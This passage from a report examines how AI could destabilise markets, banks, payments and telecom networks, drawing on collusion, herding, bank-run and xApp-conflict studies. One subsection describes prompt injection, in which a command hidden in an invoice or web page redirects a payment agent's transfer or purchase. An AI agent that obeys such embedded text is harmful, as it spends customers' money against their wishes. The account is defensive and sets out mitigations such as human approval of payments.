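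V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρE[V(s′) | s, x] }.

Here s is the situation the program observes, x is the order it places, u is the profit from that order, and s′ is the situation that follows. E is an expected value, and ρ, a number below 1, sets how much future profit counts. V(s) is therefore the most the program can be expected to earn from s onwards. The program starts without these expected values and has to estimate them by trial and error.

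When several learning programs trade in the same market, each one's profit depends on the others' orders, which keep changing as those programs learn. A firm that trains its program alone on old price records will not see what the program would learn while trading against other learning programs.

Language models can trade on news and commentary, so a single text can influence many of them at once. Changing a few words in their instructions can also change how they trade.

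### Cartels without an agreement

Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced the informed traders in a standard economic model with reinforcement-learning programs. They report that the programs came to earn more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent". In slides discussing the paper, Yang (2025) describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of Albert Kyle's 1985 model. Some traders in Kyle's model have private information about what an asset is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to everyone's combined orders. An informed trader wants to buy an underpriced asset, but each purchase raises the price and reveals some of the trader's private information.

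A simplified example with invented numbers shows why traders can make more money by holding back. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every thousand shares that either of them buys raises the price by $1. Both traders pay the final price for all their shares.

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Profit for each | Final price below true value |
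|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 | $11,100 | $3.33 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $12,500 | $5.00 |

Both traders earn more by holding back, which hurts the people who sell to them and anyone who relies on the price. But the arrangement is unstable because if one trader holds back, the other can earn about $14,100 by buying 3,750 shares.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which learning programs can still end up colluding. The first is through punishment. The programs learn to hold back as long as the price behaves as expected, and to trade aggressively for a while when it moves too far, which makes cheating unprofitable. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), this happens only when price efficiency and information asymmetry are not too high. In general, such threats work only if traders can tell from the price that someone has stopped holding back.

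The other way relies on a shared flaw in learning, which the economists call "artificial stupidity", rather than on threats. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck may avoid large orders from then on, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. If all the programs learn in the same biased way, they all trade too cautiously, and this can persist even in efficient markets. It is also a form of monoculture, because it depends on the programs having similar biases.

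In both cases, the traders underreact to what they know. Prices then contain less information, and the market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it cannot exist without agreement or intent. That may matter a good deal to a court, but somebody who sells the share at $5 below its value instead of $3.33 loses the extra $1.67 either way.

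The number of traders is a more serious problem for the theory. If five traders share the secret in the example above, each earns $5,000 when all hold back, but one that does not can earn $9,000, so the temptation is far greater than with two traders. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes one model in which prices become fully competitive with five or more learning agents. It also cites research in which adding agents does not necessarily restore competition. In a simulation by Cont and Xiong, which it also cites, learning market makers (firms that quote prices to both buyers and sellers) kept the gap between those prices above the competitive level.

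Large stocks have far more than five informed traders, so collusion seems more likely in thinly traded assets that few firms follow. These results all come from models and simulations, which show that a cartel can form without anyone arranging it, but not that one has formed on a real exchange.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

The herding experiment from the previous section comes from Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). Hansen and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System but do not speak for it. Herding here means only ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. The study repeats a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino tested 32 financial professionals. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 AI agents and averaged the decisions of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's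 Nova Pro.

The agents trade an asset with a starting price of 50. News may have changed its true value to either 0 or 100. Each informed trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time, and also sees the earlier trades. In every round the agents say what they would do after each signal, one of them trades, and the price adjusts. The experiment has two versions, each run for four sessions of eight rounds. The traders know there has been news in one version, while the chance of news is 15% in the other.

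| Share of decisions | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on good signal, sold on bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Did not trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

The models never herded in these tests, but the professionals seldom did either, so there was little human herding for AI to reduce. The models also differed widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. When news was certain, Llama 3 traded fully on its signals 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, below the human figure.

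The models' reasons for not herding are less reassuring than the result. In one round of the uncertain version, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. It avoided herding here because it mistakenly ignored the earlier trades. An informed trader who took them into account would have valued the asset at 96 or 83, depending on the signal, and bought either way.

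Hansen and Lee then gave the models extra guidance on making the most profitable decision. With this guidance, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15. Trading firms will presumably also instruct their models to seek profit, so this version may be closer to commercial use than the one in which models never herded.

The results also depended on details that should not matter, such as colour. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models traded correctly on their signals 98.5% of the time. With the colours swapped, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good.

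These models are now old. There seems to be no direct replication with 2026 models, although experiments with other designs have used newer ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) concludes that groups of language-model agents can herd, but that social influence alone need not start a cascade. A cascade also requires a feedback loop, in which the agents' choices become the signal that other agents see.

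### Bubbles in simulated markets

A bubble is a rise in price far above what an asset is worth. In a classic 1988 experiment by Smith and colleagues, people traded an asset whose expected payouts they knew, so anybody could calculate its value. They still often bid the price far above that value, until the price crashed.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a simulated auction among language-model agents. Like human traders, the agents tended to sell assets that had gained value and hold those that had lost it, and they expected recent price movements to continue. As in experiments with people, excess demand predicted later prices, and trading was heavier when agents disagreed. Changing the agents' instructions to strengthen or weaken particular habits significantly changed the size of price bubbles.

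Other researchers found calmer markets in two experiments cited by Hansen and Lee. In a 2025 experiment by Henning and colleagues, language models priced an asset close to its true value. In one by Muntoni, the models' prices were less volatile than those of human traders, but the result did not hold up when he changed the instructions or the degree of randomness in the models' answers.

These differences make it hard to generalize about how "AI" trades. A firm's instructions can matter as much as its choice of model, and outsiders rarely see those instructions. The classic experiments also call for caution because language models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. A model that behaves as the participants did in 1988 may partly be repeating those descriptions.

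### When every agent reads the same news

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader received its own signal, so traders who relied on their signals often acted differently. Real funds read many of the same company reports and headlines, so they can all sell at once without copying one another.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined this problem. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that simply responded to the gap between price and true value. What remained was correlated between models, and more so for models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. If many such models traded together, about half the variance of these leftover decisions would remain however many joined in, for the same mathematical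 reason that adding firms did not remove correlated errors in the previous section. (The statistics look firmer than they are, since the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models.)

They then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. At first, all the traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced them, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only models trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's gap was the smallest because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong. Similar behaviour helped here because the models all pushed the price towards the true value.

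In another version, every agent saw eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed true value was 25–30% too high. The average gap grew as models made up more of the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all three models had traded in the right direction every time they traded.

This was a severe test because the comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told the agents to trade on the lower value. The agents were also compared with random traders, which don't read comments and so couldn't be misled by them. Human professionals who saw the same comments might have done just as badly, but the experiment didn't include any.

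In 2000, investors fell for a fake press release about the technology company Emulex, and the company lost $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave the same release to three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their whole position, and they did the same after an invented headline.

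Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market with agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Human investors would see the news at different times and sell different amounts, which would give buyers some time to step in.

They also simulated a crash without false news. A fall about the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when the market contained 400 agents whose model sells when prices drop. The result assumes that all the agents behave this way, and it doesn't show how likely a real market is to contain such a group.

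### Calmer markets or more uniform ones?

Regulators have mostly worried that trading systems will act alike. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market volatility (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Hansen and Lee are more hopeful. Based on their main results, they think AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles, because the models relied on their own information where people sometimes followed the market.

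Both can be right. An AI trader may be less likely to copy other traders and still make the same trades, because it has read the same news and reasons in a similar way. The experiments above suggest that AI keeps prices closer to true values on most days but makes prices fall more steeply when many models share a mistake. If so, several calm years would be poor evidence that the market had become safer.

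The main unknown is how often models make the same mistake outside a laboratory. Ross and colleagues showed all agents the same misleading comments, while Hansen and Lee gave traders separate signals. A more useful experiment would test levels of shared information between these extremes, with people and several companies' models in the same market. Even that would leave out much of a real exchange. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, treats simulations as a way to generate hypotheses about markets, not as predictions, and calls AI-driven flash crashes "mechanistically plausible".

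The claim that AI would remove human panic has even less support. The professionals in the 2009 experiment did not risk losing their jobs or their clients' savings in a crash, so there was little panic to measure. A program that sells whenever prices fall has the same effect on the market as a frightened investor, even though it has no fear of losing money.

### How much live trading does AI control?

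None of the available figures directly measures how much trading AI systems do. Dou and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that algorithm-based hedge funds accounted for about 27% of equity trading, but the figure is almost a decade old, and most algorithms follow fixed rules. Wang and Saxena cite the US broker Robinhood, which reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by AI agents by September 2026. That count doesn't measure how much money the accounts hold or how often they trade. Lagarde's figure of 5% of asset managers, from an earlier section, is a share of firms, not of trades, and it covers recommendations as well as trading.

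A single percentage would depend heavily on what counts as AI trading. A language model might choose which shares to buy, a person might approve the choice, and an ordinary program might place the orders. Chatbots can also affect markets through people who ask them for advice and then place their own trades. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on the chatbot enough to affect trading and market outcomes.

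Neither the flash crash nor Knight's loss counts as a disruption caused by AI in the sense used here. Hansen and Lee wrote in 2026 that the effects of generative AI on whole markets had yet to appear. Their statement is only weak evidence that AI has caused no disruption so far, because tracing a crash to a model would require records of the model's inputs, its instructions and the orders that followed. US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the flash crash, which happened in one afternoon in 2010, even though the programs then had fixed rules.

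## What can go wrong when AI acts inside banks and payments?

Most AI in banks is used outside trading, and its mistakes there result in refused loans, blocked payments and missing cash. Banks already use it widely to score borrowers and check payments for fraud and money laundering. There is much less evidence about AI that manages a bank's own cash or agents that make payments and move deposits for customers, although these could do more damage to the financial system.

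### Credit scoring

A credit model uses a borrower's income, debts and repayment record. Many lenders now add data such as the cash flow through a customer's account, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The model typically estimates the probability that the borrower will default. The bank uses that estimate to approve or refuse the loan, or to set its size and interest rate.

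expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount lent

Suppose ten banks use the same model, and each lends £1 billion to small firms. The model puts the probability of default at 2%, and a default costs half the loan, so each bank expects to lose £10 million. But the model was trained on data from calm years, and the true probability is 4%, so each bank loses £20 million. Each bank can absorb the extra £10 million, but all ten discover the mistake at about the same time and cut back their lending together. A healthy firm that needs to renew a loan then cannot find another lender, and if it fails, its suppliers and their banks lose money too.

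Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund raises this concern in International Banker's *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?* (2026). He expects the concern to grow as AI systems start to initiate and adapt loans themselves instead of only supporting credit officers.

A wrong score can also cause the problem it predicts. If a bank cuts a sound firm's overdraft because of such a score, the firm may pay a bill late, and the late payment goes into a credit record that other lenders' models use. Those lenders then have accurate data about a problem the first bank's model helped create.

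The best results that banks report are hard to judge. The Financial Stability Board describes a regional bank whose models identified over 95% of bad small-business loans at least three months before the borrowers ran into trouble. More than 80% of the borrowers flagged as at risk then avoided default, but the case study gives no false-alarm rate. A model that flagged every borrower would catch 100% of bad loans, and most of the firms it flagged would avoid default without any help.

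### A fraud model that blocks honest customers

Fraud models use the details of each payment to decide whether to let it through, and AI now also helps write fraud-detection rules. At one large bank described in the Financial Stability Board's consultation, an AI agent looks for new scam patterns and drafts rules to detect them, which staff approve before use. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by over 20% year on year. Again, the case study doesn't report the effect on honest customers.

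The number of honest payments blocked by mistake can rise very quickly. Suppose many banks use one supplier's model, which checks 20 million payments a day. About 20,000 of these are fraudulent, and the model catches 18,000. It also wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest payments. One morning the supplier installs an update that raises that share to 2%.

| Payments per day | Before the update | After the update |
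|---|---|---|
| Honest payments blocked | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Frauds blocked | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Honest share of all blocked payments | 53% | 96% |

Although nobody has attacked the model, 380,000 more payments fail each day. Some customers cannot buy fuel or medicine, shops lose sales, and small firms that miss a payment to a supplier may owe late fees. A brief summary of the model's performance could still look respectable, because it catches as much fraud as before and 98% of legitimate payments go through.

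If one in ten of these failed payments led to a ten-minute call, the banks would need more than 800 people on eight-hour shifts to answer the phones, up from about 40 the day before. Customers with real fraud on their cards would wait in the same queue.

The banks may also take hours to find the cause, because a jump in blocked payments looks much like a wave of fraud. Only customers' replies can show that most of the payments were legitimate. At a steady rate, each hour of delay adds almost 16,000 wrongly blocked payments. A bank that mistook the jump for fraud might tighten its other rules and block more payments.

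The Financial Stability Board warns that version changes can degrade an AI system's performance, and that returning to the old version can be difficult or even impossible for some systems. A bank that runs its own model can keep the previous version ready, but one that sends payments to a supplier's model has to wait for the supplier or switch the fraud check off. If all the banks switched it off, another 18,000 frauds a day would go through.

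Money-laundering checks usually work more slowly. The model takes in identity documents, months of transactions and links between accounts, and flags customers for staff to investigate. The bank may then report a customer to the authorities, and freeze or close the account. A mistake affects other institutions when the customer's rent, wage or loan payments stop arriving there. It can also be hard to correct, because UK law restricts what a bank may tell a customer about a report.

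### When a bank manages its cash with AI

A bank's treasury department makes sure the bank can pay what it owes each day. An AI component there could use expected payments, deposit balances and market prices to decide how much cash to hold, what to sell or borrow, and when to release large payments. If it wrongly predicts a cash shortage, it may hold back a payment that another bank was counting on, and that bank may then delay its own payments. It may also sell bonds and lower their price for every other bank that owns them.

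Danielsson's London School of Economics teaching slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), list the treasury among the largest users of AI in banks but give no figures. The UK survey in the first section offers little support for this, because operations and IT had far more AI systems than any other area. However, a count of systems doesn't show how much each one controls.

Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that this use of AI could make financial crises much faster. Banks, they say, pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day they care most about survival. When a shock hits, each bank has to choose whether to "run", by selling assets and withdrawing funding from others, or to "stay". It should stay if the trouble will pass, but if a crisis is coming, it should run before everyone else does.

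When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank got out early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura acted later and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion. The slides do not attribute those decisions to AI, but such losses give banks a clear reason to want faster systems.

Suppose many banks let AI decide whether to run, that is, to withdraw their funding. One system withdraws, prices move, and the others react to the price change by withdrawing too, without exchanging any messages. They are more likely to all run if their models are similar. Central banks still respond at human speed, and a system that predicts help will come too late has more reason to run, which makes a crisis more likely. Danielsson concludes that a crisis could unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

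By the same reasoning, if the systems judge a shock to be minor, they may all stay or even buy what others are selling, so that the shock fades. The argument implies that reactions will be faster and more uniform, and that they will sometimes be right.

### Why sensible withdrawals can break a bank

Depositors face much the same choice. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once, and the bank cannot turn its long-term assets into cash quickly enough without taking a loss.

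Take a bank with £100 million of deposits, £15 million in cash and £90 million in bonds. It has £5 million more than it owes. But if it has to sell bonds in a hurry, it gets only 80p for each pound's worth. For withdrawals of w million pounds, where w is more than 15, it must sell (w − 15)/0.8 million pounds' worth of bonds. It can still cover the remaining deposits as long as

90 − (w − 15)/0.8 ≥ 100 − w,

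which holds up to w = 35. If more than 35% of the money leaves, the bank can no longer repay everyone who stayed. A depositor who expects that to happen should therefore leave too, even though the bank would be fine if everybody stayed.

AI agents could contribute to a bank run even if they don't overreact to news, because they make more customers attentive. Banks depend on most customers not watching their bank closely. Suppose attentive customers who leave at the first bad news hold 25% of a bank's deposits, and the bank can survive losing that much. If customers holding another 15% start using AI agents that read the news and react in the same way, withdrawals reach 40% and the bank fails.

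If the bank can borrow against its bonds at full value instead of selling them, it takes no loss and can pay everyone. But arranging such a loan may take hours, which would be too late in a run that lasted minutes.

### Silicon Valley Bank needed no AI

On 8 March 2023, the US lender Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. The two sums together equalled about two-thirds of the bank's $211 billion in assets in 2021. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

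The review blames people at the bank and its supervisors. The bank had failed its own tests of whether it could find enough cash in a crisis, and had no workable plan for raising it. It had also removed protection against rising interest rates and changed its assumptions so that its risks looked smaller. Supervisors saw some of these problems but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

Many other banks faced a run in the same few days. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used payment records to identify 22 of them, although only two banks failed. A few large depositors drove most of the withdrawals and moved their money to the largest banks or out of the banking system. According to the economists' summary, *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), five of the 22 banks had a run on Friday 10 March and 19 had one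 on Monday 13 March, including two that had runs on both days. The outflows had stopped by Tuesday.

This history weakens one part of Danielsson's argument and strengthens another. A serious run already takes about a day, so AI could not shorten it from weeks. The money also has to move through payment systems with opening hours. The main US system for large transfers was closed over the weekend of 11–12 March, so depositors could not have wired their money out through it on the Saturday, whatever software they used. On the Sunday, the authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and announced a new lending programme.

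But the rescue depended on that weekend. The surviving banks also needed time to borrow. Almost all the banks under pressure borrowed, mainly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, US lenders that fund other banks. Liberty Street Economics reports that three-quarters of the banks under pressure ended the week with more cash than they started with. If the withdrawals had come within a few minutes on a weekday, some sound banks might have run out of cash while still arranging those loans.

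The records also suggest that a program used by a few hundred corporate treasurers could be more dangerous than an app with millions of small savers. Ordinary households have most of their savings within the US deposit insurance limit of $250,000 per bank, so their agents would have little reason to join a bank run. Agents acting for companies with millions in one account would have a strong reason to do so.

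### Would AI depositors stay calmer?

Depositors could not easily have predicted a run from a bank's accounts. On average, banks that suffered runs held less cash than others (3.7% of assets, compared with 6.6%) and had more uninsured deposits. But the two groups overlapped considerably, and Liberty Street Economics does not fully explain the pattern. If some depositors fled sound banks out of fear, an AI agent that read the accounts carefully might not have moved the money.

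Some experiments support this hope. In the trading experiments described in the previous section, Hansen and Lee's language models relied mainly on their own information, unless the instructions pushed them towards profit. Changing the type of AI could change the result completely. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Sophia Kazinnik says language models are safer for financial stability than programs that learn by trial and error, because the language models didn't overreact and withdrawals rose smoothly as a fund's or bank's position became more fragile.

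By contrast, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, found that a simulated bank often failed. They gave fifteen AI depositors twelve rounds in which to stay with the bank or withdraw. The bank paid from its cash first and then sold assets at a discount, as in the example above. They tested seven models five times each, with the same model in every role. The bank failed in 77% of the simulations, including every one with four of the models. In a related game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would pay out later, and the borrower defaulted in 83% of the simulations.

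These rates do not predict how often real banks would fail. The researchers chose settings in which the bank could either survive or fail. The depositors could not talk to one another. Each gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdrew. A depositor that gave a 10% probability in every round would have a 72% chance of withdrawing at least once in twelve rounds, even though it always preferred to stay.

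The bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members locked in their money and had to give notice before leaving. The models were the same, so the bank's survival depended heavily on whether depositors could commit to one another. Commitments worked best when many depositors made them early. Payments for staying were less effective overall. Across the study's three games, they helped the depositors, lenders and investors but left the bank, borrower or project founder about as badly off as before.

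Communication can also make a bank run worse. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used a language model to imitate human depositors who read one another's posts. More connections between a bank's depositors made a run faster and more likely, even when the bank's finances were unchanged. The risk of failure jumped once the rate of information spillover between banks reached about 0.10. The study concerns people on social media, but AI agents that all read the same few news sources might be just as closely connected.

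Together, the experiments give no reason to assume that AI depositors would be calmer or more nervous than people. They suggest that a bank cannot assess its risk from the AI model alone. It would also need to know what the agents read, what their owners told them to do and how quickly they could move the money.

### How a document can redirect an agent

An agent that pays bills for a customer takes in the customer's instructions, account balances, invoices, emails and web pages. It then makes a purchase or a transfer, so any mistake immediately reaches the institution that receives the money.

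Language models process instructions and information as one stream of text, and they don't separate the two as reliably as a person does. If someone hides a command in an invoice, an agent that reads the invoice may follow the command as if it came from the customer. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The attacker doesn't need the customer's password, because the agent already has permission to use the account.

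A customer might ask an agent to pay this month's invoices, one of which contains text meant to redirect the payment. Criminals have long fooled human clerks with false invoices, but many companies may use the same agent, and text that works on one copy will probably work on others. Developers filter suspicious documents and train models to ignore such instructions, but no known method stops every attempt. Limits on what an agent may do, including human approval of large payments, reduce the damage when an attempt succeeds. A later section covers these limits.

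Hostile text need not contain a command at all. Danielsson recalls the London Stock Exchange fraud of 1814, when a man in uniform spread false news of Napoleon's death and the London market rose. A convincing fake report that a bank was failing could have the opposite effect today. Agents that move their owners' deposits to safety would be doing exactly what their owners had asked, and the withdrawals could turn the false report into a true one. (The use of frontier models to attack banks directly is a separate subject, for the section on attack and defence.)

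### Proof of permission

When an agent buys something, the bank needs to know that the customer allowed it. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide a record of that permission using digital signatures. The customer's device signs a statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that device and that nobody has altered it since.

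In the original design, a customer who is present sees the final basket and signs its exact contents and price. A customer who wants the agent to act later signs an instruction, such as "buy two tickets when they go on sale, for up to £100 each". The agent can complete the purchase within those limits. The card network and the bank also receive a record showing that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

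The card companies launched their own schemes in 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious program. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent and to what the customer has allowed. A stolen token would be far less useful to a thief than a stolen card number.

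In the UK, at least, agent payments were still at an early stage in late 2026, with several pilots applying for the regulator's tests.

These schemes make it much harder to forge or alter a customer's permission, but a valid permission can still lead to a bad payment. Suppose a customer signs an instruction to buy running shoes for up to £100, and a hostile web page steers the agent to a fake shop that charges £99 and sends nothing. Every signature is genuine, and the price is within the limit. The record proves what the customer allowed, which will help in a dispute, but it doesn't show whether the agent chose sensibly or who should bear the loss. (A later section deals with liability.)

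Fraud models are also a problem because they were trained on human behaviour. An AI agent may compare forty shops in a minute and buy at four in the morning from a computer in a data centre, which would look very suspicious in a human customer. Banks that treat such payments as fraud will block many legitimate ones, but relaxing the check whenever a payment carries a valid agent signature will give criminals a strong reason to hijack approved agents.

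Proof of permission also does not protect against a bank run. If a thousand companies each signed a valid instruction to move their deposits as soon as their bank looked unsafe, the bank could verify every signature and still run out of cash.

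## What can go wrong when AI runs telecommunications networks?

Banking apps, card terminals and one-time codes all depend on telecommunications networks, and operators are giving software more control over those networks. AI can make a network worse even when every program works as intended. For example, one program might send phones to a cell (the area that one radio unit covers) that another is about to switch off. Researchers have measured such conflicts in simulations and laboratories. But the large recent outages at Optus in Australia and Orange in France started in central equipment, and there is no evidence that AI played a part in either.

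### How much do operators let AI decide?

TM Forum, an industry association, grades autonomous networks on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Helps with monitoring, while people do all the work |
| 1 | Carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Runs some equipment by itself under fixed conditions |
| 3 | Notices changes as they happen and adjusts parts of the network |
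| 4 | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Runs every service and every part of the network without people |

An operator can be at different levels for different tasks. It might reach Level 4 in saving energy while people still do most of the repairs, so a single level for the whole company means little.

The first section described AT&T's automatic repairs, which would put the company at roughly Level 2 or 3, and T-Mobile's self-adjusting antennas, which fit Level 3. The French technology site KultureGeek points out that T-Mobile's own recovery figures for Winter Storm Fern do not show how much of the recovery was due to AI. Self-organising networks are older than today's AI models, and fixed rules could have done much of the recovery work.

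Verizon, which is aiming for Level 4, has already used its Ericsson controller to automate moving home-broadband customers on the mobile network from one generation of radio technology to another, which staff used to do. Ericsson claims its platform offers more than 100 control programs, TelecomTV reports.

The German operator Deutsche Telekom runs an AI agent on its live radio network. According to Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025), one part of the agent searches social media and online directories for public events, and a second estimates whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd. A third then reallocates capacity or changes settings by itself. The company says that work that took about an hour now takes a few minutes. The agent can also switch off some frequency bands in quiet periods, according to Deutsche Telekom's *AI Agents*. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche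 Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the operator now wants to automate the whole network but keep human approval for critical changes.

### Many suppliers' programs on one controller

The *radio access network* (RAN) consists of the masts, their antennas and the computers that run them. Operators traditionally bought it as a closed package from one manufacturer. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, publishes specifications for an open version in which equipment and software from different suppliers work together.

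In an open network, a controller hosts small programs, much as a phone hosts apps. Programs called *xApps* act in 10 milliseconds to one second, while those called *rApps* take longer. Some are AI components and others follow fixed rules. An operator can write its own programs or buy them from many companies.

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes four typical xApps. One adjusts when phones switch between cells, so that fewer connections drop. Another moves phones from busy cells to quiet ones, a third sets transmission power, and a fourth saves energy by turning off cells that few people are using. All four affect the same phones, and each supplier may have tested its program without the other three.

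*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) explains the three kinds of conflict that the O-RAN Alliance distinguishes between such programs. In a *direct* conflict, two programs set the same control, as when one sets transmission power low to save electricity and another sets it high to improve coverage. The controller can easily detect this kind because both commands name the same setting.

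In an *indirect* conflict, the programs set different controls, but the controls are observably linked. For example, one program turns a base station off while another tries to adjust its power.

An *implicit* conflict also involves different controls, but nobody can directly observe the link between them. Suppose a program tilts an antenna to serve a new office block. This changes the pattern of interference, and a few streets away another supplier's program starts moving phones back and forth. Both programs' records look normal, so an engineer would have to find the connection in data from the whole area.

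### A cell that switches off as phones arrive

Imagine two neighbouring cells, each with room for 100 phones. Cell A has 90 phones and cell B has 8. An energy-saving program turns off any cell with fewer than 10 phones and turns it back on when its neighbour has more than 95. When a cell has more than 80 phones, a load-balancing program moves 30 of them to a quieter neighbour.

Both programs read the same figures and act at the same moment. The load-balancing program sends 30 phones from A to B, and the energy-saving program turns B off. The 38 phones now in B lose their connection, search for another cell and all end up in A, which then has 98. That is above 95, so B comes back on, empty. A is still above 80 and B is still below 10, so both programs repeat the same actions.

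Neither program has a defect, and each would work well alone. Together they form a feedback loop that keeps disconnecting customers and uses extra energy each time the cell restarts. It counts as an indirect conflict, since any engineer knows that a cell cannot serve phones when it is off. (The numbers are invented. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues use the same clash, without numbers, to explain why operators need to manage conflicts.)

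Researchers have already designed ways to coordinate programs that save energy with programs that move users between cells. In *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026), the network notifies a traffic-steering program before a cell switches off, so that the program can move users first. After any change, the system blocks further changes to that cell and its neighbours for a fixed time. If too many users lose service while cells keep switching on and off, it also lowers the threshold for turning a cell off. *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) describes a similar design, in which the energy-saving program sends a faster program instructions on which phones to move and where.

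The drawback of the waiting time is that B has to stay off until it ends, even if a crowded train arrives just after B goes off. An operator has to choose between a network that switches too often and one that reacts late.

Saving energy also reduces speed somewhat, even without a conflict. *ONDT* (2026) used a *digital twin*, a software copy of a network, to test an AI model that decides when to turn cells off. The model cut energy use by about 35% on average, but throughput outage, a measure of how often users get too little speed, rose by 3–4 percentage points.

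### How much damage do conflicts do?

Brach del Prever and colleagues ran their main tests on Colosseum, an emulator, which they used to reproduce radio conditions in part of Rome. The test network had one base station and six phones. Two xApps controlled how many of the 50 available blocks of radio capacity went to the heaviest data users. One was designed to give these users as much speed as possible, and the other to save energy.

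When run alone, the speed program delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy program used about 5 blocks. When both ran together, the number of blocks fluctuated, speed dropped by about half, and the network used more capacity than it did with the energy program alone, so both programs missed their goals. A later table gives the speed loss for this pair as 32%, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. A pair of programs with similar goals reduced users' speed by about 16%.

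Neither program in these pairs used AI. Each drew a new setting at random four times a second, around an average the researchers chose. The study also included three xApps trained with reinforcement learning, and these conflicted much less because they shared goals. Opposed goals therefore explain the damage better than the use of AI does. Learning could still make conflicts harder to predict, as it does with trading programs.

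A conflict can also help some users while harming others. In the milder pair, users who need fast responses received more capacity, and their queue of waiting data shrank by 84%. A network-wide average would have hidden both effects.

Two newer simulations tested software that resolves these conflicts. In *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), an energy-saving program reduced transmission power, and speed fell below the promised minimum. The system waited ten seconds before treating this as a possible conflict, then found a compromise power level that met both targets. The fastest xApps could send 1,000 commands in those ten seconds.

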